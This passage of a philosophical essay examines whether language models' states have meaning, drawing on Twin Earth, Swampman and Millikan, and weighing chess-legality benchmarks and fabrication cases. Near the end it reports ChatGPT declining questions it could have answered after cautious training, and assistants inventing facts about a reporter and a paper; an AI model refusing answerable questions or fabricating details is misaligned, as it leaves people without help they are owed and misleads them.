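Søgaard also thinks the answer depends on the kind of word. In his view, the structure of a model's representations can fix what colour words refer to, while proper names depend more on chains of use. Pictures should therefore help a great deal with "red" or "north-east". They help much less with "Peano", because a photograph of him does not show his name unless someone adds a caption. It is unclear what picture would help with "justice".

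Acting on the world can teach a system something about causal words that pictures do not. A video of a barometer and the weather does not show whether moving the needle would change the weather. A robot could move the needle and see, although it could also learn the answer from text that reports such experiments.

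## Whether a difference in meaning shows in behaviour

On several leading theories of meaning, two systems can behave identically in every situation and still differ in what their states are about. On these theories, a language model whose words mean nothing would not necessarily make more mistakes for that reason. Two thought experiments show why.

### Water on Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a substance he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam considers two speakers from that year, Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, who are duplicates down to their private thoughts. He concludes that Oscar₁'s word "water" applied to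 H₂O and Oscar₂'s applied to XYZ, so what a word applies to depends on more than the state of the speaker's mind. (People are mostly water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates. Putnam has a second example that avoids this, in which the pans that Twin Earth calls "aluminium" are molybdenum.)

The same could happen with two language models. Suppose engineers on each planet train a network on everything people there wrote before 1750. The texts match letter for letter, so if the networks start with the same weights, they will end with the same weights. If a network inherits the reference of its words from the people who wrote them, one network's "water" refers to H₂O and the other's to XYZ, and no test of the networks could reveal the difference. Texts from later centuries would differ, because chemists on the two planets would write different formulas. Networks trained on those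 texts would give different answers, but only because their training texts contained different words.

Putnam thought the difference in meaning mattered only for some purposes. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, he wrote that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "There is a glass of water on the table" word for word. Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating, since a chemist would need it but a thirsty visitor would not.

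### A man made by lightning

Twin Earth changes a speaker's surroundings, whereas the philosopher Donald Davidson changed the speaker's past in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, reducing his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home, returns the greetings of Davidson's friends and writes philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Yet Davidson says that Swampman cannot recognise those friends, since he has never met them, and that his words have no meaning, because he never learned them. Davidson did not deny that an artificial object could think, but he held that it, like Swampman, would first need time to build up a history of dealings with the world.

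Ruth Millikan developed the view that selection history determines what a state represents. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she argues that Swampman, like the frog formed by chance, has no evolutionary history, so there is no fact about whether his brain is working correctly. If his brain would make "good cannibal soup", she writes, that is as much its function as thinking. She concludes that he does not think at all.

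Millikan thinks the dispute over Swampman is more than a quarrel over words, though she takes that suspicion seriously. She retells a William James story about campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept turning to face them. They had gone round the squirrel in one sense and not in another, and there was nothing more to find out. Her way of classifying Swampman, by contrast, affects what science can infer. We can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and face similar pressures. People form a kind in the same way. Swampman resembles Davidson because their insides are the same instead, so she thinks no science of human beings covers him.

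But Millikan also accepts that, at the moment Swampman appears, one can reliably infer his observable properties from Davidson's. That is enough to predict what he will do. Suppose a hard disk fault happened to produce, bit for bit, the weights of a leading language model. On Millikan's view, those weights would represent nothing, but a computer running them would score the same as the original on every benchmark.

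### Replies from function

Some philosophers respond by dividing content into an inner part, called narrow content, and a part that depends on a person's surroundings. According to Davidson, Jerry Fodor agreed that what we ordinarily call beliefs depend partly on surroundings, but argued that psychology should deal only with narrow content. Both Oscars share this narrow content, and it corresponds to what they are disposed to do, so on this view it is enough to explain their behaviour.

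Others hold that what a state is about depends on its owner's surroundings but not on the past. On this view, a state is about whatever it leads its owner to respond to and act on. Swampman can therefore think about Davidson's friends from his first minute, because he would pick them out in a crowd and answer their letters. Millikan challenges this view with a case in which someone secretly moves Putnam to Twin Earth, where he takes the place of his double. His dispositions now lead him to a stranger who looks just like his wife. The view implies that his thoughts are about this stranger, so he makes no mistake when he greets her as his wife, which is hard to believe. Millikan holds that only history can determine what a thought refers to.

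Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation. Four concern what a system is like now, and Swampman would seem to meet them. The fifth, a process of selection, concerns the system's past. Two systems that differed only on the fifth would behave alike.

So even a conclusive argument that trained states lack meaning would not, on its own, give us reason to expect any wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* consistently denies that the states are about the world while allowing that the system may be competent. Marcus, by contrast, infers directly from the lack of a semantic model that systems are unreliable and unsafe. If a semantic model is only something that one can query for correct answers, theories of reference don't support that inference. If it must have states with real content, he needs the further premise that content is what makes success reliable.

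### Does meaning explain success?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, defends a premise close to this one. Her "Functioning Criterion" says that a system has understanding only if what its states mean helps to explain what it does. When a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, the fact that her belief is about rain helps to explain her action. Titus then compares two explanations of why a language model's output makes sense. Either its processing follows what the words mean, or it follows only which words tend to occur where, and the output looks meaningful because people use words meaningfully. She calls the second explanation the "Statistical Hypothesis" and prefers it because it is simpler and because both sides already agree that the correlations exist.

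One of Titus's examples is a puzzle about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy, cares about social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia gave the problem to three programs that store one vector per word, and they chose the same impossible answer. He suggested that people's judgement also relies on vectors of this kind. Titus replies that the programs needed no idea of what a feminist is, because descriptions like Linda's occur more often near the word "feminist".

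She is surely right about those programs. For larger networks, it depends on what "following word statistics" means. If it means relying on which words go together, the hypothesis can be tested, because it predicts that a model will fail wherever the usual word combinations suggest the wrong answer. If it covers anything a network could work out from text, the hypothesis rules out no behaviour. Othello-GPT learned only from the statistics of moves, yet when researchers edited its internal board into positions that no legal game can reach, its moves still fitted the edited board.

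Titus accepts that editing experiments of this type could prove her wrong if explaining the network in terms of meaning predicted the results better than explaining it in terms of word statistics. She discusses an analysis of BERT, an early Google language model, and objects that the researchers had fine-tuned the model on sentences labelled for the same structure they then found. That objection does not apply to Othello-GPT, which was trained without labels.

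The two Oscars raise a different problem. Titus allows, for the sake of argument, that a system's internal formal properties alone cause its behaviour. The Oscars share those properties, and each gets a drink when he asks for "water". He succeeds because his internal states fit the place he lives in. His past explains how they came to fit, but they would work just as well today if they had come to fit by luck, as Swampman's did. So meaning plausibly explains success if "meaning" refers to this fit between internal states and the world, but much less plausibly if it refers to the history behind the fit.

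A system's history is still evidence of whether it matches the world. Coincidences as large as Swampman do not happen, so a system that has had no contact with some part of the world, even through text, probably does not match that part. A critic can therefore reasonably predict that models will fail where what people write and approve differs from what is true, but this is a far narrower prediction than that models will be unreliable in general.

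Titus also treats failures as evidence for her view. She cites a 2022 test in which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 failed in all ten attempts to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster. She says elsewhere that her argument does not depend on what particular systems can do. But if failures on such tests support the Statistical Hypothesis, successes must count against it, so results since 2023 are relevant.

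### Chess moves since 2023

In October 2023 Marcus wrote that the latest systems still regularly made illegal chess moves that no modestly competent person would make. He thought hopes for GPT-5 ignored the underlying fault. In chessbenchllm's public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, language models play against chess programs and one another. The ranking records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal.

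| Model | Released | Reasoning before each move | Legal first attempts | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | No | 47.8% | 299 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 86.9% | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | No | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No | 93.1% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | 98.2% | 11 |
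| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | Yes | 99.8% | 13 |

With reasoning, the strongest models of autumn 2026 rarely try an illegal move. Even so, if each move carries the same independent risk, then over 40 moves GPT-6 Astra would try at least one illegal move in about 18 per cent of games, Gemini 4 Carbon in 8 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 in about half. The Gemini and Claude figures rest on very few games. People make illegal moves too, which is why the official rules have a penalty for them, but a competent player with plenty of time would not make them in half of all games.

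GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released the month before Marcus's essay, does not reason before moving, yet it makes far fewer illegal moves than GPT-5.5 does without reasoning. Marcus's complaint therefore already had an exception when he made it, and the ability to make legal moves has not simply grown along with general ability. A high score in ordinary games may also reflect how closely those games resemble recorded ones.

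### Pieces scattered at random

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this by varying how familiar the positions were. They used 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 that arose after both sides made ten random legal moves, and 500 with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Each model received a position in a standard text code and had to give one move. The table shows the percentage of illegal answers for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

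| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three cases, and Pleiss and colleagues argue that a player who has learned them should not break them more often because a position looks strange. The increase in illegal moves is the best evidence for Marcus's view in the chess results, but some of it has other causes. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers over the whole test were not properly written moves, although the overall pattern held when the researchers scored a second notation. Scattering pieces at random must also put the player to move in check far more often than a normal opening does, and a player in check has few legal moves. A program that knew how the pieces move but tended to overlook checks would do well on the openings and badly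 on the random positions. So would many human beginners, though Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the same positions.

GPT-5 played much better with more reasoning. The researchers scored moves in hundredths of a pawn lost, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. On random placements, GPT-5 lost about 846 points per move with minimal reasoning and 299 with a moderate amount. On familiar positions, its loss fell from about 51 to 12. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the relative gain was smaller on random placements, at 65 per cent against 77, even though GPT-5 wrote about five times as much there, and they suggest that reasoning mostly amplifies memory. But in absolute terms reasoning helped most where memory was least useful, and a person would also need longer to find a good move in a bizarre position. The remaining loss on random placements is harder to dismiss, since 299 points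 per move is about the value of a knight or bishop.

These results separate whether a model contains knowledge of chess from whether it uses that knowledge in a given answer, which Marcus treated as one question. Without reasoning, the models tested do not apply the rules reliably to an unfamiliar board, so they contain at best a partial model of the game. GPT-5 did much better with reasoning, using the same weights, so the weights already contained knowledge that its quick answers had failed to use. *LLM Chess* (2025) also found a clear gap between models that reason and models that do not. Many leading models of the time had trouble even finishing a game against a weak opponent, but that test measures instruction-following as well as chess ability.

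None of this answers Marcus's question about how many bishops are left after 37 moves. According to its method description, chessbenchllm shows each model the current board before every move, and Pleiss and colleagues also supplied the position. Marcus's question requires the model to track the position from the moves alone. Most club players would also lose track if they heard 37 moves read aloud without a board, and nobody would conclude that they had no model of chess. A wrong count would be strong evidence of a missing model if the board were in view, but it is weak evidence when the model has only the moves. It also matters whether the model may write down the position as it goes or pass the moves to an ordinary chess program, which would always count correctly.

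### Old habits on new questions

Marcus predicted more broadly that systems built on correlations would not reliably support inferences on novel questions. Such systems can now clearly answer some novel questions. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, for example, cannot have found the answer in its training text. But in mathematics, a system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail a check, so we can infer little from one success about how often the same model's first answer to an unfamiliar question is right.

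The tests in invented physics come closer to what Marcus had in mind, and there the systems often went back to the real laws although the observations contradicted them. Such errors can come from a missing or faulty model of the world, but they can also come from habit. A British visitor to France who looks the wrong way out of habit before crossing the road can still have a good model of French traffic and describe it correctly if asked. One can distinguish the two cases by giving the person or system a reminder and more time. If the error disappears, the model was present and a stronger habit had overridden it. If the error persists with all the relevant facts in view, a missing or faulty model is the better explanation.

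The Linda problem shows that a single error proves little about understanding. People who give the impossible answer know what a bank teller is, and the logic is simple once someone points it out. Titus uses the case to show that a program can match people without understanding. It also shows that someone who understands can give an answer that fits the associations of words better than their meaning. A sceptic who treats every such answer from a language model as proof that it has no model of the subject would have to say the same about most people who took the test.

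### Invented facts

Marcus's last complaint was about fabrication. When the reporter Kaya Yurieff tried a LinkedIn assistant that used OpenAI's technology, it credited her with an interview with the YouTube star MrBeast that she had never done. Marcus blamed this on the system having no internal model of what she had done with her life. It probably had none, but a stranger wouldn't have one either, and a stranger asked to describe Yurieff's career would usually admit to knowing nothing about it. The assistant's failure to hold back was therefore a separate fault from its lack of facts.

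According to figures Titus quotes, InstructGPT, which OpenAI developed from GPT-3 using human ratings, scored twice as high as GPT-3 for truthfulness on a standard test. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers such as "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have said something false. Titus concludes that the training had not given the system a grasp of truth. The result also means that a system can invent far less while knowing about as much about the world as before, so how often it invents things is a poor measure of whether it has a model of the world.

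Knowing when not to answer is also a kind of knowledge, and here the early evidence was less favourable. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said that training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. A system that could estimate its own ignorance well would decline mainly the questions it was going to get wrong. People are far from perfect at this too, but inventing something about a text the system has in front of it would point to a missing model. When Titus gave ChatGPT a draft section of her paper to summarise, the summary referred to "Statistical Outcome Models", a term that appears nowhere in the paper. Her own term was "Statistics-of-Occurrence Models", which she shortens to SOMs, and ChatGPT had apparently made up a phrase to fit the initials.
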